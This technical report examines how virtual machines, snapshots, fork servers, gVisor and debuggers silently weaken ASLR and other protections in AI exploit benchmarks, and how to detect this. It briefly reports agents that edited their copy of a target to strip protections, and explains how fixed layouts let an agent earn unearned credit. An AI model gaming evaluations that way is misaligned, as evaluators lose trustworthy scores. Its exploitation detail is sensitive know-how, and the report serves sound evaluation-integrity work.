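A target in a full virtual machine runs on the guest kernel, so the host's `randomize_va_space` setting does not affect it. The guest kernel's build options, boot parameters and settings determine whether the target gets ASLR. Virtual machines also make it easy to save a running target and restore it many times, and every restored copy has the same addresses.

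### Boot parameters and borrowed kernels

The boot parameter `norandmaps` turns off address randomization for ordinary programs by making `randomize_va_space` start at 0. `nokaslr` turns off KASLR, which randomizes only the kernel's own address. Kernel developers often add `nokaslr` so that a debugger's addresses match the kernel file. If it stays in a launch script, kernel exploits are tested without KASLR, but tests of ordinary programs in the same virtual machine are unaffected.

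The `norandmaps` boot parameter sets only the initial value of `randomize_va_space`. A start-up script inside the guest can later set it to 2, which enables ASLR for programs that start after that. The harness usually passes boot parameters from outside the guest's disk image, so someone who reviews only the image will miss them.

MicroVMs are virtual machines with most of the usual hardware and start-up work removed. Amazon uses Firecracker to run them for its cloud services, and Kata Containers uses lightweight virtual machines to run containers that Docker or Kubernetes can manage like ordinary ones. *KASLR in the age of MicroVMs* (Holmes, Waterman and Williams, 2022) notes that both projects distribute configurations for small guest kernels. A target in an Ubuntu image under Kata therefore uses Ubuntu's programs and libraries, but the guest kernel's configuration sets its default number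 of random address bits.

### A faster boot without kernel randomization

Linux usually randomizes its own address (KASLR) early in the boot process. A small loader in the kernel file decompresses the kernel, moves it to a random address and corrects the addresses inside it. Firecracker skips the loader, and therefore KASLR, by jumping straight into an uncompressed kernel. In tests by Holmes and colleagues with the kernel file already in memory, this cut boot times by 20 to 36 percent, depending on the kernel.

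A kernel can therefore start at the same address every time even when its configuration enables KASLR and its boot parameters omit `nokaslr`. QEMU and another monitor, Cloud Hypervisor, can boot an uncompressed kernel in the same way. ExploitGym's kernel tasks use a boot option to switch KASLR on or off. If someone moved these tasks to a monitor that skips the loader, both conditions would run without KASLR, and anyone comparing the results could wrongly conclude that KASLR makes no difference to the agent.

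Holmes and colleagues modified Firecracker to choose the guest kernel's random address before starting the guest. Booting this way was on average 4 percent (about 2 milliseconds) slower than with no KASLR. On a kernel configured for microVMs, it was 22 percent faster than letting the loader choose the address. Ordinary programs don't need this change, because the guest kernel still randomizes each program's memory layout at launch.

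### gVisor's own memory layout

gVisor, the container runtime with its own kernel-like layer, handles the container's system calls and chooses its programs' addresses. The constants in gVisor's *arch_amd64.go* (2018), as the file stood in July 2024, come directly from Linux. They allow up to 2^28 positions for libraries and for PIE code, which matches Linux's default on 64-bit x86. If gVisor has a smaller address space to work with, it can reduce the range for libraries to as few as 2^26 positions.

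The functions that choose these addresses don't check `randomize_va_space` or any personality flag, so users can't turn randomization off. An unlimited stack size still selects the older layout, but gVisor adds a random offset to that layout too. According to gVisor's compatibility table, the `personality` system call is unimplemented and returns "invalid argument". `setarch -R` should therefore fail, and gdb should print its warning and run the program with ASLR on.

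The more likely labelling error under gVisor is therefore to mark a run "ASLR off" when ASLR is on, for instance because pwntools ignored the failed call.

Reading `randomize_va_space` is not a reliable way to check for ASLR in gVisor. The July 2024 list of kernel settings in gVisor's *tasks_sys.go* (2019) doesn't include it, so a script that looked for the file would have failed even though ASLR was on. A contributor from Tencent, which uses gVisor to train AI agents, added the file on April 3, 2026 (gVisor, 2026). Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) write in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that such gaps are usually easy to fix by "wiring up static files". If this file is also static, a 2 in it is fixed text that doesn't show whether ASLR is on.

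Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. Tan and colleagues compared gVisor with an ordinary container runtime on 74,379 coding tasks and found almost equal pass rates, 86.91 and 86.78 percent. These results are good evidence of compatibility but little evidence about mitigations, because most software passes its tests with or without ASLR.

### A small kernel that had no ASLR

A unikernel is a single program, with one address space, that combines an application with only the operating system code it needs. OSv, a unikernel that runs in a virtual machine, by default loads the application at 0x100000000000 and starts looking for stack memory at 0x200000000000, so separate instances have nearly identical layouts. *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* (Wollman and Hastings, 2026) describes a 93-line change that randomizes the addresses of the application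 and its stacks.

Their constants leave about 20 random bits for each, or roughly a million positions, compared with 268 million for a 64-bit program on x86 Linux. The heap moves with the application, so one leaked address can reveal the location of both. Libraries and very large allocations still have predictable addresses, so an attacker who can use code in a library may not need an address leak.

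The new code also depends on RDRAND, a processor instruction that produces random numbers. Without it, OSv falls back to the old fixed addresses. OSv would therefore lose the new protection on a virtual machine whose processor model lacks RDRAND, even if the OSv image is unchanged.

The effect on boot speed was small but uneven. Across three rounds of tests, Wollman and Hastings measured average boot times from about 106 milliseconds shorter than the original to 34 milliseconds longer. They report no significant difference in the last two rounds, but they used Levene's test, which compares the spread of results, not their averages. In the second round, the confidence intervals for the two averages don't overlap, so a slowdown of around 5 percent is plausible.

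### Why copies share a layout

Linux chooses a program's addresses only at exec, so anything that copies the process later also copies its layout. The stack canary is stored in the process's memory, so the copies usually share it too.

A fork server launches a program once and then forks a new copy for each connection or test. The copies skip loading and initialization, which saves start-up time. Each copy has its own process ID and can crash without harming the others, but all of them inherit the same memory layout, so an address that an agent learns from one copy is also correct in the next.

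For years, Android apps have started as forks of a parent process called Zygote, which has already loaded the shared system code. *From Zygote to Morula*, by Lee, Lu and colleagues, identified this design as a weakness in Android's ASLR. Copperhead, which developed a hardened version of Android, published the memory maps of the phone service and the calendar app on Android 5.0.1. The base addresses for the stack, the executable and the library region were the same in both.

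A snapshot does the same to a whole virtual machine. The monitor writes the guest's memory to a file, and each restore resumes from that file. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that Firecracker can restore a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds, compared with about 200 milliseconds to boot a microVM for Amazon's Lambda service. Tools such as CRIU can save and restore ordinary processes without a virtual machine.

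Instances restored from the same snapshot start out identical by design. *Aquifer* (2026) describes a system for sharing snapshots between machines, in which a shared snapshot must stay unchanged so that "each instance observes identical initial state". Brooker and colleagues were concerned about the random values that snapshots duplicate, such as encryption keys and identifiers meant to be unique. The copied memory also includes the addresses chosen by ASLR.

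A repeated memory layout distorts a measurement when the harness adds the fork server or snapshot to save time and the real program would get a new layout after every crash. If the real program forks its workers, a test that does the same is realistic, and an agent that exploits the repeated layout has found a real weakness.

### An example with 50 resets

Suppose an agent attacks a 64-bit x86 server whose library addresses each have 28 random bits. The agent may reset the server 50 times, so it gets 51 attempts. One harness relaunches the server at each reset, while the other restores a snapshot that the evaluator took just after the server started. The addresses below are illustrative.

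| Attempt | Library address after a relaunch | Library address after a restore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x7f3a1c652000 | 0x7f3a1c652000 |
| 2 | 0x7fe20b4d9000 | 0x7f3a1c652000 |
| 3 | 0x7f915e07b000 | 0x7f3a1c652000 |
| 51 | 0x7fc4739a6000 | 0x7f3a1c652000 |

Suppose the agent has found an address leak that always crashes the server. Relaunching the server loads the library at a new address, so the agent has to find a leak that leaves the server running. If the environment restores a snapshot instead, the library's address stays the same, and the agent can use the address from its first attempt in its second.

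Suppose each crash reveals four of an address's 28 random bits, and the agent can choose which four. With restores, it learns the whole address in seven attempts and has 44 of its 51 attempts left to use it. With relaunches, it knows at most four bits of the current address and has to guess the other 24, so its chance of guessing correctly at least once in 51 attempts is about 1 in 329,000.

Blind guessing benefits much less from a repeated layout. If a 32-bit library's address has 8 random bits, 51 guesses have about an 18 percent chance of success when the layout changes each time and a 20 percent chance when it doesn't. With 28 random bits, both chances are negligible. Repetition therefore matters most to an agent that can carry information from one attempt to the next.

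The usual settings look correct in both harnesses. Inside the restored guest, `randomize_va_space` is 2, the server has no `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` flag, and its addresses look random. Testers can detect the repetition only by comparing addresses across resets.

### When to take the snapshot

An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by taking the snapshot before the target starts. The harness then launches the target after each restore, so the guest kernel generates a new layout. But the snapshot also contains the state of the kernel's random number generator. If nothing adds fresh randomness after the restore, two copies may use the same addresses for the first program they launch. Before launching the target, the harness should make sure the guest has reseeded its generator.

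Linux randomizes the kernel's address only at boot, so restoring a snapshot of a guest that has already booted also repeats that address. ExploitGym starts its kernel targets anew for each connection. If someone restored a snapshot instead to save time, a kernel address leaked in one connection would help an attacker in the next.

| Reset method | Target's layout | Kernel's address | Time for 50 resets, before any launches |
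|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a running target | Repeats | Repeats | 0.2 seconds |
| Restore a booted guest, reseed, launch the target | New | Repeats | 0.2 seconds, plus reseeding |
| Boot a new microVM, launch the target | New | New, if the boot method supports KASLR | 10 seconds |

(The times use Brooker and colleagues' figures of 4 milliseconds for a restore and 200 for a boot.)

Ten seconds adds little to a two-hour test, but launching the target can take much longer. On Lambda, loading and initializing a customer's code takes from 20 milliseconds to 60 seconds, so 50 launches would take between one second and 50 minutes. Brooker and colleagues note that C and C++ programs tend to initialize quickly. Most memory-corruption targets are written in those languages, so relaunching them should usually be fast enough to be practical.

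A harness can also launch fresh targets in advance and discard each one after a single use. Lambda similarly keeps a small pool of booted microVMs to hide boot time. *Firecracker*, the paper that introduced Amazon's monitor, reports a memory overhead of less than 5 MB per microVM, so 50 waiting targets would add less than 250 MB to the memory the guests themselves use.

### Remedies that restore uniqueness

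Brooker and colleagues compare three ways for software to avoid reusing random values after a restore:

- **`MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND`** lets a program mark memory that the kernel should erase before a snapshot. A random number library that finds its state erased knows that it must reseed.
- **VmGenId**, which Microsoft introduced, gives the guest a new 128-bit random identifier after a restore. Software can use it as a seed.
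- **SysGenId** increases a counter after a restore and can notify programs. The harness can wait until all of them have responded before it sends any requests.

These methods add little overhead. Reseeding took 11 microseconds with random bytes from the kernel and 0.6 microseconds with bytes from the processor. Checking for erased memory had no measurable effect on the speed of OpenSSL's random number generator.

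They do not change the target's memory layout, though, because a running program contains many pointers that depend on it. Replacing the canary is also difficult, because functions that were running at the time of the snapshot have the old value on the stack and would fail their checks when they return. The practical remedy for both protections is to relaunch the target. A SysGenId notification could trigger the relaunch but doesn't perform it.

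A similar remedy works for a fork server: the forked process execs the target again, which gives up some of the time and memory that forking saves. Lee and colleagues proposed Morula, a replacement for Android's Zygote that gives apps separate layouts. Copperhead expected to adopt this approach in its own system. It judged that Morula removed much of the start-up delay but did not reduce memory use, and thought it might be acceptable in standard Android on devices with plenty of memory.

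## Checking a running target for missing protections

Containers, emulators and debuggers weaken mitigations at different layers, so a check of only one layer can pass while ASLR is off. The most reliable method is to start the target several times, exactly as the harness does, and compare its memory layout across runs.

### What each check can miss

The easiest check is `checksec`, a script that reads a program file and reports whether it has PIE, canaries, RELRO and a non-executable stack marking. In its usual mode it doesn't start the program, so its output is the same whether or not the kernel randomizes addresses. "PIE enabled" means only that the program's code can be loaded at a random address.

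The kernel checks two conditions at launch before it randomizes a process's memory layout. The OpenShift audit rule from STIG A View reads `randomize_va_space`, which covers only one of them. `/proc/PID/personality`, which Cook used to show gdb's effect, covers the other. A script should test bit 0x40000 in that file rather than match the text 00040000, because a process with a second flag set might show 00440000.

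Entropy settings can also overstate the protection. After the kernel's alignment change removed nine bits of entropy from the load addresses of large libraries, `vm.mmap_rnd_bits` still read 28. In the mailing-list thread *Limited/Broken functionality of ASLR for Libs >= 2MB*, a kernel developer asked whether the kernel could at least not "mislead userspace" about the entropy these settings display.

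The memory map in `/proc/PID/maps` lists the addresses and permissions that the kernel gave each region of a process, whereas the settings only influence them. It usually also shows a loss of NX, because the stack or heap is then marked `rwxp` instead of `rw-p`.

The table shows whether each check would reveal five of the problems from earlier sections.

| Check | Host setting is 0 | Inherited flag | QEMU user mode | Snapshot of a running target | Large libraries missing 9 bits |
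|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `checksec` on the file | No | No | No | No | No |
| `randomize_va_space` | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| `/proc/PID/personality` | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| One memory map | Yes | Yes | Only to someone who knows QEMU's preset addresses | No | No |
| Maps from several separate launches | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maps from the harness's own resets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

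### Which process to examine

An evaluator has to check the process that the agent will attack, not another program run from a `docker exec` shell in the same container. Docker's runtime starts that shell, so it doesn't inherit personality flags from the target's launcher. If the start script successfully disables address randomization with `setarch -R`, programs run from the new shell will still have randomized addresses even though the target doesn't.

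The agent's own copy of the target can be just as misleading. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its evaluation logs for cheating, it found agents that had edited their local copy of a target's source code to remove protections. The edits never helped, because the remote target ran its own version. An evaluator who inspected the edited copy would have found a weakness that the scored target didn't have.

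CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* argues that, for measurement, it matters whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. This also applies when mitigations are silently weakened, because an agent may solve the task exactly as instructed, without cheating, and the score still doesn't measure what the evaluator thinks it does.

The host's administrator can read the memory map of a target in a container without adding any tools to the container. With Docker Desktop, this is done from inside its virtual machine. For an emulated target, the host's map is harder to interpret because it mixes QEMU's own regions with the guest program's, and a changing `guest_base` can make fixed guest addresses appear to move. A small test program, built for the same processor as the target and started by the same launcher, avoids this by printing the address of one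 of its own functions.

### Addresses that reveal a fixed layout

Some layouts are recognizable from a single memory map. Without address randomization, PIE programs on 64-bit x86 load at 0x555555554000, which the kernel calculates by taking two thirds of the highest user address, 0x7ffffffff000, and rounding down to a whole page. Shared library addresses then begin with 0x7ffff7, and the stack ends at 0x7ffffffff000. On arm64 with 48-bit addresses, the same rule puts the program at an address that begins with 0xaaaaaaaa.

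A randomized program would almost never have these addresses, so finding them in one map is enough reason to stop a run. Their absence is weak evidence that ASLR works, because a restored snapshot or QEMU could also produce a map without them.

### How many launches are enough

To find out which bits of an address change, compare every launch with the first one:

varying bits = (a₁ XOR a₂) OR (a₁ XOR a₃) OR … OR (a₁ XOR aₙ)

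Here a₁ to aₙ are the addresses of the same region in *n* launches. On each later launch, a random bit has an even chance of matching its first value, so it looks constant over all *n* launches with probability 2^-(*n*-1). For 20 launches, that is about 1 in 524,000. If a library address has 28 random bits, the chance that at least one of them looks constant over those 20 launches is about 1 in 19,000.

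The number of varying bits is only an upper limit on the entropy. Suppose a harness keeps 16 snapshots of a running target and restores one at random for each reset. After 20 resets, all 28 bits of the library address will probably have changed at least once. But the library has only 16 possible positions, which is 4 bits of entropy.

Counting repeated addresses exposes this. Among *n* launches there are *n*(*n* - 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-*b* if the address has *b* random bits. So, approximately:

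expected matching pairs = *n*² / 2^(*b*+1)

Twenty resets with the 16 snapshots would produce about 12 matching pairs, while 28 random bits would almost never produce one.

Counting matches takes many launches when the entropy is high. With 65,536 launches, the expected number of matching pairs is about 8 at 28 bits and 0.5 at 32. If three or more matches count as evidence for 28 bits, the chance of a wrong conclusion is about 1.4 percent whether the true entropy is 28 or 32 bits. The launches take 11 minutes for a program that starts in 10 milliseconds, and 18 hours for one that needs a second. Comparing bits usually distinguishes 28 from 32 much faster, because lowering `vm.mmap_rnd_bits` removes the highest bits, and 20 launches are enough to see that they no longer change.

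### How sampling found nine missing bits

In *ASLRn’t*, the security researcher zolutal describes finding the alignment fault by accident while writing a challenge for a security competition. More than the last 12 bits of a library address stayed the same. zolutal then ran `cat` 1,000 times and combined the C library's base addresses with OR, which leaves a bit at 0 only if it was 0 every time. The result was 0x7fffffe00000, which ends in 21 zero bits. The much smaller user-space loader gave 0x7ffffffff000, with the normal 12, so the C library had lost nine bits of randomness. In a 32-bit program, the C library loaded at 0xf7c00000 on every launch.

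Comparing with the first launch is better than a plain OR, which can't distinguish a random bit from one that is always 1. The choice made no difference for this fault, because alignment forces bits to 0.

The fault affected libraries of at least 2 MB stored on any of several common file systems, on kernels from version 5.18. zolutal confirmed it on ext4 and btrfs and, from reading the kernel's code, expected it on ext2, xfs and fuse. Two hosts with the same kernel can therefore give the same target different entropy if they store its libraries on different file systems.

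Ubuntu's automated tests had already detected the 32-bit fault. The Launchpad bug report *test_021_aslr_dapper_libs* includes the output. The test, which took 0.144 seconds, printed a library address three times, got 0xf7c81790 each time and failed. With 8 working random bits, three identical addresses would occur once in 65,536 attempts, so the failure was strong evidence of a fault.

The 64-bit versions of the test passed in the same log. The test fails only if the address never changes, and a library with nine bits missing still has more than 500,000 possible positions. Three launches can therefore detect a fixed layout but not weakened randomization. Detection also did little good by itself. The bug had been public for over a year, zolutal found, and hardly anyone seemed to have noticed.

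### The Illusion of Randomness

*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study of ASLR on desktop operating systems, measured the same loss with far more data. A test program recorded about 60 addresses per run, including those of libraries, stacks and memory blocks of different sizes. The study collected more than four million samples on each of two Linux kernels, one from before the change and one after.

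The study estimated entropy with the Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek estimator, which works from how often values repeat, because estimating it directly from the frequency of each address would have required too many samples. The study needed 3.8 million samples to keep the estimator's bias below 5 percent even for 35 random bits, the most that an x86 address could have.

| Region on 64-bit x86 | Estimated bits, Linux 5.17.15 | Estimated bits, Linux 6.4.9 |
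|---|---|---|
| Libraries smaller than 2 MB | 28.85 | 28.85 |
| Libraries larger than 2 MB | 28.85 | 19.02 |
| Program code (PIE) | 28.86 | 28.84 |
| Main stack | 30.83 | 30.84 |

If these kernels used the default of 28 bits for libraries, the estimate of 28.85 is 3 percent too high, which is within the allowed bias. The estimate for large libraries is almost exactly the 19 bits expected from the alignment rule.

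The study also tested its estimate with a real attack. The exploit targeted a known bug in an old version of `sudo`, used one fixed C library address and ran repeatedly until it worked. With 19 random bits, this should take 524,288 attempts on average. Over 500 trials, the average was 555,765 attempts, or about 33 minutes, which is 6 percent more than predicted. An average over 500 trials typically varies by about 4.5 percent, so the result agrees well with the estimate.

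Measuring the entropy of each region separately can miss weak randomization between regions. On both kernels, the distance between a program's code and its heap had only 13 bits of entropy, so a leaked heap address would eliminate most possible positions of the code. An evaluator can measure such distances from the same memory maps, without extra launches.

Windows and macOS choose library addresses at boot, so relaunching a program shows the same library addresses each time, even when randomization is working as designed. Evaluators have to compare memory maps across reboots. The study therefore required thousands of restarts. It found at most 19 bits of entropy for programs and libraries on Windows 11, and roughly 11.5 to 15.5 bits on macOS.

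### What developers have fixed since

Ubuntu responded with the increase in random bits that broke ThreadSanitizer. Cascardo (2023), in *LP*, proposed setting the number of bits to the maximum for both 64-bit and 32-bit programs, and Launchpad's *Autopkgtest failures on amd64* shows a build of kernel 6.5 with 32 and 16 bits respectively. The alignment rule still removes nine bits from each, leaving large libraries with 23 and 7. Seven bits allow just 128 positions, yet a test that fails only when three addresses are identical would almost always pass.

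In the main kernel, *don't force huge page alignment on 32 bit* (Yang Shi, 2024) instead exempted 32-bit programs from the alignment rule. openSUSE's copy of the patch dates the change to the third release candidate of Linux 6.8. The exemption worked for 32-bit programs on 64-bit kernels but had no effect on 32-bit x86 kernels, which don't set the configuration option it relied on.

Dormann (2024) reported the gap that July in *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch*. Perez (2024), replying under the same title, tried a 32-bit virtual machine and saw "no randomness at all". Perez then rebuilt the kernel with a corrected condition and posted the results of ten launches on each kernel in the discussion of Shi's patch. The C library loaded at 0xb7c00000 every time on the old kernel and at ten different addresses on the new one. Shi's follow-up extended the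 exemption to all 32-bit machines.

Perez's ten new addresses also show why the number of varying bits is only an upper limit on the number of random bits. Nine bits changed, but all the addresses lie within 238 pages, which is what 8 random bits, with their 256 possible positions, would produce. The ninth bit changed only because adding the random offset sometimes carried into it.

The loss remained for 64-bit programs. When Torvalds removed the build option that Aquini had added, he called it a "wrongheaded workaround" but wrote that the kernel could perhaps take randomization into account when it aligns 64-bit mappings. The C library did not benefit from the alignment at the time because each of its segments was too small to use a 2 MB page, according to Florian Weimer of Red Hat (quoted in Wheeler, 2024). Evaluators using a 64-bit kernel from 5.18 onwards should assume that large libraries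 have nine fewer bits of randomization than the configured number, unless they measure otherwise.

### Detection by the grader

A grader can also detect reliance on fixed addresses after the agent submits an exploit. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI models on 41 bugs in the V8 JavaScript engine and scores up to 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. To score the exploit capabilities, the grader runs each submission in three rounds. It picks new random values for every round, such as the location of a test value and the address to which the exploit must redirect execution, so an exploit that hard-codes a value from one round fails in the next. The grader credits a capability only if all three rounds succeed.

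After the runs, a separate program searches the records for eleven kinds of problem, including large hardcoded addresses. Across 615 runs of the main experiment, it found 429 submissions with such an address, and none of them earned credit for it. Many of these may have been guesses or placeholders, since Lee and Brumley give 0x12345678 as a typical example.

These rejections do not show that ASLR was on. The grader chooses the values that change between rounds, so they would change even if the process's layout never did. Lee and Brumley used V8's normal release builds and list ASLR among the active defenses, but they do not describe checking the process's layout.

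| Capability | What the grader checks | If the layout were fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leak an address in the program, the C library or the stack | The submitted address lies in that region | A constant would pass |
| Read or write any address | The exploit reads or changes a value at an address the grader supplies | Would still show access |
| Redirect execution | The processor jumps to a random page | Would still show control |
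| Run chosen code | The main thread takes on a random name | Would still show code execution, perhaps without a leak |

The three address-leak flags would therefore no longer show that the agent had leaked an address. With 28 random bits, a constant address would fall inside a 2 MB library about once in 500,000 launches, and it would have to do so in all three rounds. In a fixed layout, the agent could read the address in the debugger that the benchmark provides, submit it every time and get credit without leaking anything. The later search for hardcoded addresses would probably flag the submission, but it doesn't change the score, and it might miss an exploit that calculates the address from smaller numbers.

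The grader could fix this by saving a region's position in each round and stopping scoring if all three rounds give the same one. It already needs that position to check a leaked address. Each grading request already starts V8 twelve times, so this would need no additional launches.

### A launch gate

A launch gate runs before the agent starts and stops the run if the target's observed protections differ from the declared ones. It could work as follows:

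1. The task's configuration states which memory regions should move, how many random bits they should have, whether a reset should change the layout, and whether NX and canaries are on.
2. The harness starts the target in the normal way and reads the memory map of the process it would serve to the agent.
3. It resets the target 20 times, also in the normal way, and compares the maps.
4. It runs a control exploit, whose correct outcome the evaluator knows in advance.
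5. If every result matches the declaration, the harness launches a fresh target and lets the agent connect.

The gate should also stop a run if a protection is on but the configuration declares it off, because the task is then harder than its label. It shouldn't require a new memory layout where the real program wouldn't have one. For a server that forks its workers, the configuration should declare that the layout repeats until the server itself restarts.

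The control exploit contains addresses that the evaluator recorded from an earlier launch. It must fail when ASLR is on and succeed when ASLR is off. Without the second test, an exploit that fails for another reason, such as a different library version, would look like proof that ASLR works. The exploit must also depend on a complete address, because one that replaces only the end of a pointer can succeed despite ASLR. The alignment fault made this easier, as zolutal points out, because it made the last two bytes of some library addresses predictable instead of only the last one.

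A similar control can test NX by trying to run injected data. This catches a flaw in QEMU versions before 7.2, which listed the stack as non-executable in the memory map but still ran code from it. Evaluators who don't want to keep a working exploit for each target can use a small program that jumps to any address it is given. This program tests the launcher, the kernel and the emulator, but not how the target was built.

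The host's settings can change during a run, so the harness should also save the memory map after every reset and stop if the layout repeats unexpectedly. It must keep these records where the agent can't read them, since they contain the addresses that ASLR is supposed to hide.

### Cost and false alarms

If a target starts in one second, 20 launches take 20 seconds, or 0.3 percent of a two-hour run. Across all 898 tasks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, this would add about five hours of machine time. If a target takes 30 seconds to start, 20 launches would add ten minutes per run, which is harder to justify. For these slower targets, three launches are enough to find a completely fixed layout, and the evaluator can measure the number of random bits once per machine type with a small test program.

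The chance of a false alarm depends on the rule and on how much entropy a working target has:

| The run stops if | 64-bit target, 28 random bits | 32-bit target, 8 random bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 launches have the same address | Negligible | 1 in 65,536 |
| Any 2 of 20 launches have the same address | 1 in 1.4 million | 53 percent |
| An expected random bit never changes in 20 launches | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 65,536 |
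| A control exploit with a fixed address succeeds once | 1 in 268 million | 1 in 256 |

A rule that works well for 64-bit targets can be useless for 32-bit ones. If a control exploit succeeds against a 32-bit target, the harness should repeat it, because the chance of two lucky successes in a row is only 1 in 65,536. The comparison should use 20 launches rather than 10, because with 10, about 5 percent of healthy 64-bit targets would have at least one bit that seems constant.

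People may learn to ignore correct alarms that they have seen before. Ubuntu's test also starts programs with an unlimited stack size, and it failed under that condition on an old 32-bit kernel. According to Launchpad's *Kernel security test test_021_aslr_dapper_libs failed on 3.2 Precise i386*, older kernels behaved the same way, so the developers didn't count the failure as a regression and closed the report as "Won't Fix". Launchpad's *Tests in ubuntu_qrt_kernel_security (021, 022) complains about ASLR not functional* records a similar failure on an old arm64 kernel, so the weakness was not confined to x86. A distribution can reasonably leave such a fault in an old release, but an evaluator who gets the same alarm should either remove the unlimited stack setting or declare that the target's libraries are not randomized.

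## How far missing protections change exploit results

No published study appears to have measured how much accidental weakening of protections changes an AI agent's exploitation score. The closest evidence comes from researchers who switched protections off on purpose and compared the results. If every target in a run lost the same protections by accident, the score should be close to the one measured with those protections deliberately off. If only some targets lost them, the score should fall between the results with protections off and on.

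### Directions of error

A fault in the test environment can raise or lower a score. It also distorts any comparison between runs with mitigations on and runs with them off.

| Fault | Score in the affected runs | Measured effect of mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Target labelled "on" has lost a protection | Too high | Too small |
| Target labelled "off" still has a protection | Too low | Too small |
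| Target has ASLR, but the agent's debugging copy doesn't | Too low | Too large |
| Target has no ASLR, but the agent's debugging copy does | Too low | Too small |

A debugger that turns ASLR off slows the agent down only on targets that have ASLR. An evaluator who compares targets with and without ASLR therefore blames the mitigations for failures that the debugger partly caused.

When a target keeps its protections in an "off" run, the error matters most to people who study the mitigations themselves. The agent looks weaker than it is on unprotected software, and the mitigations look less useful because the "on" and "off" runs differ less than intended.

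### ExploitGym with mitigations off and on

Wang and colleagues gave each model one two-hour attempt per task with the mitigations off, then re-ran its successes with them on. The table shows the number of successes with mitigations off and with them on.

| Model | Userspace programs (520 tasks) | V8 (185 tasks) | Linux kernel (193 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
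| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

The four other models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1. The mitigations were ASLR, PIE and canaries for userspace programs, and a randomized kernel address and restricted user namespaces for the kernel. For V8, they were ASLR and the heap sandbox, which stops an attacker from using a corrupted JavaScript object to access arbitrary memory.

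Judging by these figures, if all the userspace targets had lost their protections without anyone noticing, Mythos Preview's score would have been about four times too high, GPT-5.5's seven times and GPT-5.4's 19 times. Opus 4.6 would have scored 12 instead of zero.

Missing mitigations also change comparisons between models. Mythos Preview solved 1.5 times as many userspace tasks as GPT-5.5 with the mitigations off, but 2.5 times as many with them on. If one laboratory tested GPT-5.4 on targets that had silently lost their mitigations and another tested Mythos Preview on protected targets, GPT-5.4 would appear to win by 38 to 25.

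Some of the differences between models may be due to chance. Mythos Preview kept 23 percent of its userspace successes and GPT-5.5 kept 14 percent, a gap that chance can easily produce in samples of this size. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, which kept 5 percent, is harder to attribute to chance. The models also solved different sets of tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

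The second round's design makes the mitigations look more effective than they probably are. Wang and colleagues re-ran only the solved tasks, so they missed any task that a model failed the first time but would have solved on another try with the mitigations on. Such tasks probably exist, since agents solved 239 tasks across all runs, including some with a six-hour limit, compared with 157 in Mythos Preview's two-hour run. If a second try with mitigations on had let Mythos Preview solve 2 percent of the 413 userspace tasks it originally failed, its "on" count would have been about 33 instead of 25.

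Each re-run was also a single attempt, and agents often fail to repeat a success even when nothing has changed. Wijayadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 CyberBinGym tasks. The chance of producing at least one exploit on a task was 11.7 percent with one run, 20 percent with two and 25 percent with three. These rates imply seven successful runs, with three tasks solved once and two solved twice. When one run solved a task, another run on the same task therefore succeeded only about two times in seven.

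At that rate, a second run against the 20 targets exploited in CyberBinGym might have succeeded on only about six, even without any changes to the targets. The fair comparison for the two exploited after a rebuild with more protections may therefore be six, not 20. This estimate rests on only seven successes, but Wijayadi and colleagues also caution that variation between runs and failures to deliver the service contributed to the drop.

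ExploitGym has no such repeat rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may repeat their successes more often than GPT-5.6 did on CyberBinGym, where agents had no source code. Even so, the ratios of four, seven and 19 are best read as upper estimates.

### When only some targets lose their protections

Suppose a share *f* of the targets labelled "on" are in fact unprotected. The expected number of successes is then:

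expected successes = (1 − *f*) × successes with mitigations on + *f* × successes with mitigations off

If the harness spreads tasks evenly over five machines and one is misconfigured, *f* is 20 percent. Mythos Preview's successes on the userspace tasks would then rise from 25 to 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 107 = 41.4.

| Share of targets without protections | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
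| None | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 percent | 29.1 | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| 20 percent | 41.4 | 22.2 | 9.2 |
| 50 percent | 66 | 40.5 | 20 |
| All | 107 | 71 | 38 |

If one in five machines were unprotected, Mythos Preview's score would rise by two thirds, GPT-5.5's would more than double, and GPT-5.4's would more than quadruple. If a quarter of GPT-5.5's targets were unprotected, its score would match Mythos Preview's on fully protected targets.

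A score of 41 out of 520 is a success rate of 8 percent instead of 5, which could be mistaken for the result of a slightly better model. The exact score would depend on which tasks ran on the bad machine. If the harness assigned tasks at random, the score would usually fall between about 34 and 49.

Errors in both conditions can hide much of a mitigation's effect. If 20 percent of the "on" targets are unprotected and 20 percent of the "off" targets are protected, Mythos Preview's expected exploit counts are 41.4 for "on" and 90.6 for "off". The evaluator would conclude that 46 percent of its exploits still work with the mitigations on, when the correct figure is 23 percent.

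### Why losing ASLR alone should matter less

The estimate of 41.4 is near the upper end of what losing ASLR alone could cause, because ExploitGym's "off" condition also removes stack canaries. When a host setting, an inherited flag or a debugger disables ASLR, the canaries stay in place. Unlike canaries, PIE gives no protection once ASLR is off.

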